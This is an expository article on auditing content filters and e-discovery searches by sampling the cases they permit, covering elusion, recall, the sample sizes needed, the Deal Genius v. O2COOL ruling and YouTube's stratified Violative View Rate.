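# Auditing automated content filters by sampling the cases they permit

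## What a sample of permitted cases can show

An automated filter stands in for a written policy, and it either permits or flags each case. A permitted case goes through, while a flagged case goes to a reviewer or is removed. Email providers filter incoming mail, social networks filter posts, and law firms use similar tools to find the relevant client documents they must give the other side in a lawsuit. The filter may be a list of keywords or a large neural network.

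The people who run a filter can easily learn when it flags harmless cases, because reviewers find them among the flagged cases and users tend to complain when their harmless posts vanish. There is no such signal when the filter permits a violation (a *miss*), and nobody has any reason to open that case among the many ordinary ones. The usual remedy is to draw a random sample of permitted cases, have a person or a second model judge each one against the policy, and use the misses in the sample to estimate the total number. The method is simple, but the result is easy to misread, mostly because misses are rare.

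### The two-by-two table

Suppose a filter handles 1,000,000 items a day. It flags 10,000, 8,000 of them correctly, and permits the other 990,000, of which 990 violate the policy.

| | Violates the policy | Does not violate it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 2,000 (false alarms) | 10,000 |
| Permitted | 990 (misses) | 989,010 | 990,000 |
| Total | 8,990 | 991,010 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers can fill in the whole top row by checking the flagged items. For the second row, the filter's log gives only the total, 990,000 permitted items. The top row doesn't help to divide that total into correct permits and misses, because 8,000 correct flags and 2,000 false alarms are compatible with no misses or with 100,000. Dividing it requires a second verdict on permitted items.

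*Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013), a survey of document search in litigation, defines the two rates that matter most here. *Recall* is the share of all violating cases that the filter flags (8,000 out of 8,990, or 89%). *Elusion* is the share of permitted cases that are misses (990 out of 990,000, or 0.1%). Elusion is easier to estimate because the auditor needs to sample only the permitted cases. To estimate recall, the auditor multiplies elusion by the number of permitted cases to estimate the misses, then divides the number of correct flags by the total of correct flags and misses.

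That further step is worth taking because a low elusion rate alone is little evidence that a filter works. Violations make up 0.9% of the traffic in the example, so a filter that flagged nothing would still have an elusion rate of only 0.9%. Oard and Webber give the same warning about searches of large collections that contain few relevant documents.

Reddit's moderation has had both a low elusion rate and low recall. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, sampled comments that were still standing in 97 of the site's most popular communities and checked them against eight norms that nearly all of those communities share, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry. They estimated that 6.25% of the standing comments from 2016–17 broke at least one norm, which is the elusion rate if Reddit's moderators and their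 software are treated as one filter. About 94% of what stayed up was therefore acceptable, but moderation had removed only an estimated 4.86% of violations, which is the recall. For December 2020, the elusion rate was 4.28% and recall was 10.54%. Recall would have to be much higher to be good, though it would probably be somewhat higher if measured against the communities' own rules, since some of them deliberately allow things that the eight norms forbid.

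An elusion rate is easily confused with a false negative rate. Park and colleagues used a set of classifiers to pick out comments for human checking, and report that these classifiers had a "false negative rate" of about 1%. They measured the share of *unflagged* comments that broke a norm, which is an elusion rate. A false negative rate is the share of all violations that the classifiers missed. In one run of their worked example, a video-sharing community, the classifiers flagged 1,249 of 5,000 comments. About a fifth of the flagged comments and about 1% of the rest were real violations, so the classifiers caught roughly 250 violations and missed 38. On these numbers, they missed about 13% of the violations, and their recall is 87%, not the 99% claimed in the paper's introduction.

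*Prevalence* is the share of violations in everything that reached users. (In litigation, the word usually means the share of relevant documents in the whole collection before anyone searches it.) Prevalence equals the elusion rate if the filter blocks flagged items before anyone sees them and staff restore none, because users then see exactly the 990,000 permitted items. If flagged items stay up until a reviewer gets to them, users may see all 1,000,000 items, which would make prevalence 0.9%. A sample of everything users saw would then fairly describe what they were exposed to, but it would be a poor guide to what the filter misses because it would also include violations the filter caught too late.

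Counting views instead of items changes the figure again. If the permitted items get an average of 100 views each, 99 million in all, and the 990 misses get 1,000 each, the misses account for 1% of views, ten times the elusion rate. Both figures are correct, but an auditor who wants to know how well the filter works should sample the permitted items with equal probability, before user complaints have led staff to remove the worst ones.

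### Permitted does not mean harmless

People who lack a second verdict on permitted cases often assume that whatever the filter let through was harmless. In the example, this assumption sets the misses to zero and recall to 100%, whatever the filter does. It also makes a better filter look worse. If a new filter flagged the 990 misses along with everything the old one flagged, those 990 would be counted as false alarms, and measured precision (the share of flags that are right) would fall from 80% to 73%.

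The assumption also does damage in training. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, collected more than two years of moderators' decisions from 49 Reddit communities. Moderators had reviewed and removed some comments, reviewed and explicitly approved others, and never reviewed the rest, which were by far the largest group. Approvals leave no public trace, so researchers normally cannot tell approved comments from unreviewed ones. Developers who build moderation classifiers therefore generally train them on removed comments and never-reviewed ones, treating the never-reviewed ones as harmless.

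Samory trained simple word-based classifiers in this standard way, separately for each community, with equal numbers of comments in each class. Their median accuracy on other comments of the same two kinds was 74%. Accuracy fell to 58% when they had to decide, as moderators do, whether to remove or approve a comment under review. They recognised only 46% of the approved comments, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

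The reason seems to be that never-reviewed comments are mostly bland. Approved comments resemble removed ones in their anger, swearing and insults, because moderators are asked to review heated exchanges. So the classifiers had learned to tell heated comments from bland ones, and the 74% measured success at that easier task. Samory's result concerns false alarms rather than misses, but both arise because nobody had judged the never-reviewed comments.

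Samory tried several rules for picking never-reviewed comments to stand in for approved ones, but none worked well. The best rule raised the share of approved comments recognised from 46% to 54%, but raised overall accuracy only from 58% to 59%. Choosing the most toxic never-reviewed comments worked worst. Samory suggests this is because some of them did break the rules and a moderator would have removed them on sight. Park and colleagues estimate that 6.25% of standing comments are violations. If that is right, a developer who labels standing comments harmless gives the classifier the wrong label for about one in sixteen of them.

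### How many cases to draw

Let p be the elusion rate. One permitted case drawn at random is not a miss with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n of them in a row contain no miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

(Auditors normally draw without putting cases back, which makes the draws slightly dependent. With 1,000 cases out of 990,000 the difference is too small to matter.)

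In the example p is 0.001, so the probability that a sample of 1,000 permitted items contains no misses is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. An auditor who reads 1,000 items a day from this filter will find no misses on more than one day in three, although 990 violations get through every day. For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, 0.999^n has to fall to 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which is just under 3,000.

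The same formula also gives an upper limit on an unknown elusion rate p when a sample of n cases contains no misses. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, sets (1 − p)^n, the chance of finding no misses, equal to 0.05 and solves for p, which gives an exact 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so np ≈ 3 and the limit is about 3/n. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero, and gives it for samples of more than 30.

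If a sample of 1,000 permitted cases contains no violations, the bound is 0.3%. In the example, 0.3% of the permitted pile is 2,970 misses, and with 8,000 correct flags, recall would be 73%. A clean sample of 1,000 is therefore compatible with a filter that lets through more than a quarter of all violations. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower the bound to 0.1% and raise the worst plausible recall to 89%.

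*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises considering how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, as well as the number of patients. The same applies to filter audits, because if a reviewer overlooks half of the violations, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 3/n to 6/n.

Once the sample contains misses, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many it contains. When misses are rare, the 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the estimate, is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number found. The table gives exact intervals for the example, assuming that each sample contains exactly the expected number of misses and that the number of correct flags is known to be 8,000.

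| Sample size | Misses found | 95% interval for the elusion rate | Recall this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | 59% to nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% | 81% to 94% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 87% to 91% |

The sample in the first row is close to useless. The second would reveal a filter that is failing badly, and perhaps that is all an auditor needs. The third requires ten times as many cases as the second and gives an interval about a third as wide.

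*How many to sample*, a statistical guide to monitoring animal welfare, tabulates the sample size needed for the expected upper confidence limit to lie 10% above the true rate. At 95% confidence, that takes 5,711 cases when the true rate is 5% and 29,799 when it is 1%. Multiplying each sample size by its rate gives nearly the same expected number of events, 286 and 298, which supports the claim that precision depends on the number of misses in the sample. By that standard, the filter in the example would need about 300,000 reviews, close to a third of everything it permits in a day. Hardly anyone will pay for that many, so auditors of good filters have to accept wide intervals, pool many days, or sample more heavily where they expect to find misses.

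Park and colleagues ran into the same constraint. They wrote that labelling random comments was not tractable because so few are violations, so they concentrated their human labelling on comments the classifiers had flagged. To check the unflagged remainder, they read 400 such comments for 2020, of which five (1.25%) broke a norm. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.9%, so the true rate might be a third of the estimate or more than twice as high. When they halved the number of labels on flagged comments, from 32 per community to 16, the interval on their main 2016–17 result widened from 1.77 to 2.58 percentage points, close to the 1.4-fold increase that the square-root rule predicts.

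The *sampling rate*, the share of permitted cases that go to review, is therefore not very informative by itself. A 1% rate on the example's filter yields 9,900 cases a day and about ten misses. On a small forum that permits 10,000 posts a day with the same elusion rate, 1% is 100 posts, and the sample will contain no misses on nine days in ten. A service that permits 990 million items a day would get the same ten misses from a rate of 0.001%. If an organisation announces only that "we audit 1% of permitted content", readers still need to know how many cases it reviewed and how many misses it found.

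### Complaints

User complaints cost far less than random samples. A reviewer who checks cases against a policy looks for violations of that policy, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that reports from individuals can also reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

Complaints are a weak measure of what a filter misses, though, because their number depends on the users as much as on the filter. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites figures from the UK communications regulator Ofcom showing that only 20% of UK internet users in 2023 had reported the last harmful content they came across, although 86% of social media users in another survey knew that they could. Children report less. The Lisbon Council, a think tank, cites an Ofcom survey of May 2026 in which 12% of those aged 11 to 17 who had met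 harmful content reported it. In Ofcom research on why children don't report, participants mainly said that they didn't trust the service to respond, and they seemed to report only what they saw as more severe.

Suppose that users of the example's service report one miss in five, so the service hears about 198 of the 990. If users then lose faith in the reporting system and report only one in ten, complaints fall by half while the filter performs as before, and a manager who watches the complaint count will see an improvement. The reported misses are also not a fair selection. The title of the ingroup-bias study states its finding about who reports what, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* notes that when people air problems on social media instead, the problems that surface are those likely to go viral. Some complaints are not about misses at all. *Social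 Media Harm Abatement* (2025) describes how civil society groups often report content that they consider a violation, and the platform replies that it is not.

A survey of randomly chosen users avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on people coming forward. *Social Media Harm Abatement* cites a company's survey in which 11% of users aged 13 to 15 said that someone had bullied them on the service in the previous seven days, and 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance. Outsiders can also run such surveys, whereas estimating prevalence requires the ability to draw content at random. But because a survey counts people and an elusion rate counts items, the two figures can differ widely without contradicting each other. By the detection formula, a user who views 200 permitted items a day at an elusion rate of 0.1% views 1,400 in a week and, if the misses are spread evenly,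 has a 75% chance of seeing at least one.

### Constructed test messages

Auditors can also write or collect violations themselves, send them through the filter and count how many it flags. They know the right answer in advance, so they do not need a reviewer, and they do not have to wait for rare violations to occur.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, applied this method to AutoMod, the tool that streamers on the live-video platform Twitch use to screen their chat. They set up channels that only the research team could see, to keep the material from the public. One automated account posted over 107,000 comments, some hateful and some benign, from four existing research datasets. A second account recorded the comments that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back. With all the hate-related filters at their strictest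 setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments.

That is a poor result, and the researchers got it without access to Twitch's internal data. But 22% is recall on this particular collection of messages, and recall varied widely across the four datasets in it, from 41% on one to 19%, 7% and 6% on the others. The overall figure therefore depends on how many messages the researchers took from each. It also depends on the definition of a violation, which came from the datasets' annotators. For one dataset, the team counted a comment as hateful only if it had the highest possible offensiveness score, and recall dropped further when they relaxed that threshold.

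At those rates, about 5,300 of the example's 8,990 daily violations would get through if real violations resembled the dataset on which AutoMod did best, and about 8,450 if they resembled the one on which it did worst. The test cannot show which figure is closer to the truth for Twitch's actual chat, because the test messages did not come from that chat. For the same reason, it gives no elusion rate or prevalence.

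Constructed messages can be sent repeatedly under fixed conditions. Shukla and colleagues sent one set of 100 hateful messages on its own and then again with 100 benign messages mixed in, and AutoMod blocked the same 35 both times. An auditor who repeats such a set every month will notice if the filter's behaviour on it changes. If users start posting a kind of violation that the set does not contain, the set's score will not change, and the filter's new misses will appear only among the permitted cases.

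## Checking what a keyword search left behind in a lawsuit

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Lawyers call this *discovery*, and they call a document that fits a request *responsive*. The side that holds the documents searches them, and the side that asked for them cannot look through the collection to see what the search left out. Oard and Webber note that the law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one, at a cost in proportion to the dispute.

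A company's email can run to hundreds of thousands of messages, and a reviewer reads perhaps 50 or 60 an hour, so lawyers filter the collection first. The simplest filter is a list of search terms, and lawyers read only the documents that match. A newer method, *technology-assisted review*, uses a classifier that learns from lawyers' decisions. In what is probably its most common form, the software repeatedly gives reviewers the highest-scoring unread documents and retrains on their decisions, and the team stops when responsive documents become scarce. Either filter usually leaves most of the collection in a discard pile, called the *null set*.

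Lawyers are bad at guessing how many relevant documents a search has missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched the documents about a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area. For each of 51 requests, they kept searching until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found only 20%. Since 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, the results must have looked good to them.

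The usual check is an *elusion test*, in which lawyers read a random sample of the null set (the documents the search did not select) and count the responsive ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that reviewing the selected documents, however many, cannot replace this reading. They also prove that to show a null set of N documents contains fewer than m responsive ones, an auditor must read on the order of N/m documents from it, even if none are responsive and the auditor can choose each document based on earlier results. A simple random sample comes within a constant factor of that minimum.

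### Deal Genius v. O2COOL

According to the law firm Sidley, Deal Genius sued O2COOL in federal court in Illinois in a patent dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck. O2COOL accused Deal Genius of wilful infringement in return, and complained that it was not getting all the relevant emails. The court appointed a special master, Philip Favro, to deal with the emails. His July 2023 ruling, *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, describes what happened.

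In January 2023, the parties agreed to an order that required Deal Genius to redo its email production using four of O2COOL's queries, then run an elusion test on the remaining documents, called the null set. These were the documents that matched no query and those that matched but that Deal Genius's reviewers had judged nonresponsive. Deal Genius had to disclose the size of the null set, the size of the sample and the number of sampled documents it produced. The two sides then had seven days to discuss further searches.

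Deal Genius produced 54 documents on 3 March. Ten days later it reported that it had sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in the null set and found two responsive ones, which it handed over. O2COOL let the seven days pass and took the matter up only after Favro asked about it in April. It then proposed a variation on an earlier query, which had looked for documents containing "fan", a word beginning with "neck" and a word beginning with "infring". The new query replaced the "infring" condition with the surname of either of two people outside the lawsuit. It matched 28 documents in the null set, and Deal Genius agreed that all of them were relevant. O2COOL next asked for a version without "neck". That matched 50 documents, counting emails together with their attachments, of which 18 were unique, and Deal Genius refused to review them.

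Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the 18 documents and produce any that were relevant. He considered this a trivial burden, and he held that Deal Genius had waived the seven-day limit by running the previous query. He also distrusted the elusion test. It had found two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397, a rate of only 0.083%, but Favro estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained in the null set. He had rounded the rate to 0.08% and applied it to a later null set of 662,502 documents. Deal Genius had drawn its sample from a null set of 590,706, for which the estimate is about 490, and had not explained the change in size. Because the sample contained only two misses, the estimate is imprecise. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.010% to 0.30%, or roughly 60 to 1,780 documents.

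Deal Genius had sampled about one document in 246, so a random sample had an 89% chance of missing all 28 documents that the new query found. Favro was therefore wrong to think it telling that the sample contained none of them. The test also pointed to some 490 misses, so finding 28 of them hardly discredits it.

His other objection was that Deal Genius had exported the entire mailboxes of two employees, including years of email outside the scope of the case, and that this kept the sample from catching relevant documents. He was partly right, because the extra email makes the estimate of missed documents less precise. It doesn't change the expected number of misses, since it lowers the elusion rate by the same factor that it enlarges the null set. Suppose half the null set was out of scope and contained no misses. If Deal Genius had removed that half before drawing 2,397 documents, it could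 have expected to find four misses instead of two. The estimate would still be about 490, but its interval would narrow to roughly 130 to 1,260.

The ruling seems sensible, though the elusion test supports it better than Favro acknowledged. The test had already indicated that responsive documents remained, and a query whose 28 hits were all relevant recovers them with far less reading than random sampling, which at this rate takes about 1,200 documents to find one. However, a targeted query cannot establish an upper limit on how many remain.

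### The missing half of the recall calculation

Calculating recall from the 490 misses also requires the total number of responsive documents that Deal Genius found, which Favro's ruling doesn't give. The ruling mentions the 54 documents from March and "well over two thousand" others that Deal Genius had produced late, after earlier complaints. The table shows what recall would be for three different totals, given the same elusion result.

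| Responsive documents found | Recall if the search missed 490 | Recall if it missed between 1,780 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 22% to 89% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 53% to 97% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 97% to 99.9% |

With 50,000 documents found, the sample of 2,397 is plenty. With 500, it can't distinguish a good search from a dreadful one.

A fixed pass mark for elusion therefore makes little sense. Favro says parties may agree to stop looking when elusion falls below a benchmark, such as 2%, but may want to search further when the null set is large and responsive documents are rare. In this null set, 2% would be about 11,800 documents. A search that found 2,000 responsive documents and missed 11,800 would pass with a recall of 14%.

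### Where the sample of 2,400 comes from

Deal Genius's figure of 2,397 has little to do with the case. It comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion p to within a margin E at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

With E = 0.02 and p = 0.5, n is 2,401. Calculators give slightly different results, partly because some adjust for the size of the collection. Grossman and Cormack report 2,395, 2,399 and 2,405. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) remarks on an "odd fixation" with 2,399 among e-discovery practitioners. It also describes a rule that ends a review once the number of documents read reaches 2,399 plus 1.2 times the number of responsive documents found so far.

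The formula uses one half because p(1 − p) is largest there, so the sample will be big enough whatever the true rate is. That suits an opinion poll, where support for a candidate may well be near 50% and an error of two points is tolerable. It suits a null set less well, because the 2% margin means two percentage points of the whole pile. For Deal Genius, the planned margin was therefore about 11,800 documents either way, while the estimate was only 490. The actual interval is much narrower because the rate is far from one half, but its upper end is still about 30 times its lower end.

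To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, Deal Genius would have had to find almost 100 of them, which would have meant reading about 100,000 documents. At 55 documents an hour, that would have taken about 1,800 hours, compared with 44 hours for the sample it drew.

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, suggest that lawyers say "a random sample of size 2,400" instead of "margin of error of ±2% at a 95% confidence level", because the latter phrase leads people to think they have measured *recall* to within two percentage points. In their view, such a sample may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

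### Documents that the reviewers got wrong

Reviewers' mistakes, as well as sampling error, can make recall estimates wrong. A technology-assisted review usually leaves three piles: documents that reviewers read and marked responsive, those they read and rejected, and those nobody read. The elusion sample often comes only from the unread pile, and lawyers then calculate recall as if reviewers had judged every document they read correctly.

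*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, works through a hypothetical review of 5 million documents. Its author, Douglas Forrest, works for an e-discovery firm and has advised plaintiffs, who generally want stricter tests.

| | Marked responsive | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
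| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive in the pile | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test on the unread pile gives a recall of 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. Including the samples from the other two piles lowers this to 225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000), or 37%. Most of the drop comes from the very pessimistic assumption that 40% of the rejected documents were responsive. Grossman and Cormack suggest perhaps 10%, which would give a recall of 59%, still far below 76%.

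Both corrections lower the estimate of recall. Wrongly accepted documents inflate the count of documents found, and wrongly rejected ones are misses that an elusion test leaves out because it samples only the unread pile. Sampling error aside, the test therefore gives an upper limit on recall, so it can show that a review was bad but not that it was good.

The gap can be large. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) compared the methods in a live lawsuit, with trained barristers as reviewers. They concluded that the elusion test gave "inconsistent and improbably high recall estimates". According to ACEDS, one recall estimate fell from 94% to 65% when the sample covered all three piles, and another fell from 91% to 55%. Grossman and Cormack, who co-wrote the study, had long argued for the wider sample and so had a stake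 in the result, but the arithmetic makes a gap of this kind hard to avoid.

ACEDS also quotes a June 2026 working paper from the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample contained no responsive documents, so the software reported 100% recall. When an expert judged a random sample of the entire collection without knowing how the review had treated each document, recall was 64%. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement about what counts as responsive. Grossman and Cormack say that two competent teams reading the same documents agree on at most about 70% of those that either team marks responsive. Even a careful review will therefore seldom score much above 70% against an independent expert, so 64% is not as bad as it looks next to 100%.

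Grossman and Cormack's remedy is to sample every pile and mix the samples before anyone reads them. They would draw 400 documents from those marked for production, 400 from those that reviewers rejected and 1,600 from those that the classifier excluded. If search terms had removed documents beforehand, they would draw another 1,600 from those. Mixing matters because a reviewer who knows that every document in a sample was discarded has a hint about the expected answer. In an ordinary elusion test, the reviewer always has that hint and usually works for the side that would prefer to find nothing, as when Deal Genius judged its own sample.

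An audit also needs extra samples because losses multiply from stage to stage. In Grossman and Cormack's example, search terms catch 70% of the responsive documents, the classifier finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the responsive documents that reach them. Overall recall is then 42%, although a test of the classifier alone would show 80%.

Courts have begun to require the wider sample. In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation in April 2025, a magistrate judge rejected a defendant's plan to validate its classifier with an elusion sample alone and ordered samples from the full set of documents. She was reluctant to impose a method on the party doing the search, but found on a limited record that the defendant had not shown that its own method was reasonable. ACEDS reports a similar ruling against Uber.

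### The defence of the test

The arguments for elusion testing are mainly cost and simplicity. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, by Lilith Bat-Leah, compares it with sampling the whole collection. Only the responsive documents in a whole-collection sample help to measure recall, so when they are rare, nearly all the reading is wasted. In an elusion test, every document in the sample counts towards the elusion rate.

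Bat-Leah accepts that a fixed sample size is a mistake and instead calculates the size from a recall target. Suppose a review has found 4,000 responsive documents and left 100,000 unread, and the lawyers want to show recall of at least 75%. The review can then have missed at most 1,333 responsive documents, an elusion rate of 1.33%. If the lawyers expect a rate of about 0.65%, a sample of 1,078 unread documents is enough, provided that no more than seven are responsive. In her example the sample contains three, which implies a recall of between 83% and 99%. She estimates that a sample of the whole collection would have needed around 5,000 documents to measure recall to within five points, though that is a more precise result than the elusion test gives.

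This procedure is much better than defaulting to a sample of 2,400. If Deal Genius had found 2,000 documents and aimed for 75% recall, it could have missed at most 667, a rate of 0.11%. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would have required a sample of about 2,650 documents even if none of them were misses, so its sample of 2,397 was too small whatever the review found.

But Bat-Leah's examples assume that the reviewers coded every document with perfect accuracy, which the critics dispute. Where no search terms were applied first, the amount of review is not much of an objection to Grossman and Cormack's remedy, because their three samples also total 2,400 documents. The lawyers do lose some precision about the unread pile. If the sample from it contains no responsive documents, the upper limit on the elusion rate is 0.23% with 1,600 documents and about 0.15% with 2,400. For most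 cases, that seems a small loss in exchange for finding out whether the reviewers were rejecting responsive documents.

### Review by language models

Some legal teams now give a language model written instructions and have it classify every document. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) explain how to validate this kind of review. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells such a tool, but their advice on sampling is close to the critics'. For most cases they recommend one random sample of the whole collection, judged by people who don't know what the model decided.

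If the model's decisions are final, it either accepts or discards every document, and there is no separate group that humans read and rejected. An elusion sample then covers all the model's misses, and a second sample from the accepted documents supplies the rest of the recall calculation. In practice, lawyers often check some of the results and overrule the model, which reintroduces human error. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore advise testing the finished production as well as the model.

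A language model also lets the team measure recall before paying for the full run. Lawyers write the instructions, try them on a few documents, revise them, and then test them on a random sample of the collection. If the results are poor, they revise and test again, which risks fitting the instructions to the test sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the filter is fixed before anyone looks at the audit labels, so a team that rewrites its instructions after seeing the results needs a fresh sample. Ahmadia and colleagues add that whoever writes the instructions should not see the test documents, and that a new model or a change in the collection may require another test.

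Rare documents are still hard to count. Ahmadia and colleagues say that about 1,000 documents are typically enough for the advance test, assuming that responsive ones are not too scarce. If 2% of the collection is responsive, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 responsive documents. A model that flagged 16 of them would have an estimated recall of 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. They also point out that estimating recall to within five points takes about 385 *responsive* documents, which at 2% means reading more than 19,000 documents.

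They also work through an example using elusion. A collection of 500,000 documents contains an estimated 10,000 responsive ones. The review discards 491,500 documents, and a sample of 1,500 from the discards contains ten responsive ones. The elusion rate is therefore 0.67%, which implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the 10,000 as exact when it also came from a sample.

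Forrest expects that the parties who receive documents will also use language models, looking for gaps such as an email that refers to an attachment nobody produced, or a person who took part in important conversations but whose mailbox nobody searched. Such gaps can justify a further search, as the two surnames did for O2COOL. But estimating how much is missing still requires a sample of the null set, which only the party that holds the documents can draw.

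## How YouTube divides its review effort by risk

Deal Genius drew its sample from the null set at random, so nearly all the documents reviewed were unlikely to matter. An auditor can instead sample more of the cases that a classifier rates as more suspicious. The estimate stays unbiased if the auditor knows each group's sampling rate and weights the results to match.

YouTube divides its review effort by risk to calculate its *Violative View Rate*, the percentage of views that go to videos which break its Community Guidelines. Liu, writing from inside Google, sets out the mathematics in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, describes the design and tests it on an invented population in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). Google commissioned and paid for his assessment.

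### What the rate counts

YouTube samples views, so a video with a million views is a thousand times more likely to enter the sample than one with a thousand. A trained reviewer then judges the video. According to CNET's *YouTube shares how many times rule-breaking videos get viewed*, a view of any length counts, even if the viewer stopped watching before the violation. YouTube excludes spam, as well as livestreams that have not become on-demand videos.

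The result is a prevalence weighted by views, not an elusion rate, so it includes the views a video got before the filter caught it. YouTube could therefore lower this prevalence by removing the same videos sooner, or by recommending them less, without reducing the number of videos it never catches.

The rate covers violations that nobody had noticed before the sample, which counts of removed videos cannot do. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, the 2021 post that introduced the metric, claimed that automated flagging detected 94% of all violating content on the site. But that figure seems to be the share of *removed* videos that machines flagged first, which is how YouTube's enforcement reports count detection. Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* puts that share at about 99% for April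 to June 2026 (11 million of 11.15 million removed videos). The share would still be 99% if YouTube's machines missed half of all violations and nobody else found them either.

### Why a uniform sample fails

Liu's rule of thumb is that an estimate needs roughly 100 violations in the sample to have a relative error of at most 20%. This matches the square-root rule, since 2 divided by the square root of 100 is 0.2.

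At a violation rate of 0.2%, finding 100 violations requires sampling about 50,000 views. Barnett uses a sample of 4,000 views a day, in line with YouTube's practice. A uniform sample of that size would contain about eight violations, and the margin of error would be about 70% of the estimate.

YouTube also wants a separate rate for each policy, and uniform sampling is far less efficient for measuring these. If one view in 100,000 breaks a particular rule, a uniform sample would need 10 million views to find 100 violations, and a daily sample of 4,000 views would contain none on 96% of days.

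### Splitting 4,000 views among five strata

YouTube has several classifiers with different goals, and the one it uses here is designed to flag videos broadly. It gives each video a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a greater chance of a violation. The score isn't a probability, though. Liu explains that developers often train such classifiers on data with an artificially high share of violations, so the scores reflect how common violations are in that data rather than on the site.

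YouTube therefore uses the score only to sort views into five strata, and uses past verdicts to estimate what share of the views in each are of violating videos. Four of the strata are ordered by score, from lowest to highest risk. The fifth holds views of videos that have no score, such as those uploaded just before the sampling.

To see how many views each stratum should get, let W be its share of all views, p its violation rate and n the number of views that YouTube draws from it. The overall estimate is the sum, over the strata, of W times the rate that reviewers found there. The variance of that estimate is the sum of

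W² × p(1 − p) / n.

Drawing one more view from a stratum reduces its term by about W² × p(1 − p) / n². If the reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the auditor can gain precision by moving a view from the second to the first. At the best split no such move helps, so the reduction is the same everywhere, which means that

n is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)).

When violations are rare, 1 − p is nearly 1, so the rule becomes W × √p. A stratum whose violation rate is 100 times higher should have about ten times the sampling rate. Liu derives the same square-root rule for weights that can vary with every score, and Pinterest's daily audit uses continuous risk weights of this sort.

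Barnett applied YouTube's allocation method to a hypothetical population that he describes as similar to the real one. The table compares his split with the average split from a uniform sample and lists the number of violations reviewers could expect to find.

| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Views in a uniform sample | Views in YouTube's split | Violations expected in YouTube's split |
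|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 3,200 | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 400 | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 200 | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 40 | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 160 | 234 | 0.6 |
| All | 100% | 0.2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 24.4 |

For the lowest-risk stratum, W × √(p(1 − p)) is 0.0179. The values for all five strata add up to 0.0341, so this one gets 52.5% of the sample, or 2,098 views. Reviewers will spend about half their time on these views and find about one violation a day. This is worthwhile because the stratum contains a fifth of all violations, and only views sampled from it can show whether that is still true.

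Simple random sampling gives a day's estimate a standard deviation of √(0.002 × 0.998 / 4,000), or 0.071 percentage points. YouTube's split gives 0.0341 / √4,000, or 0.054 points, which is 24% lower. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to match that. Nearly all of the gain comes from sampling the strata at different rates. If YouTube sampled each stratum in proportion to its share of views, the standard deviation would be 0.070 points.

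The number of violations in the sample triples, from eight to 24. Precision improves by much less than it would under the square-root rule, because the violations now have unequal weights. Each violation found in the lowest-risk stratum adds 0.038 percentage points to the day's estimate, compared with 0.004 for each one in the high-risk stratum. The 24 violations give about the same precision as 14 would in a uniform sample. Liu reports a somewhat larger gain in practice, with more than three times as many violations and an interval over 30% narrower.

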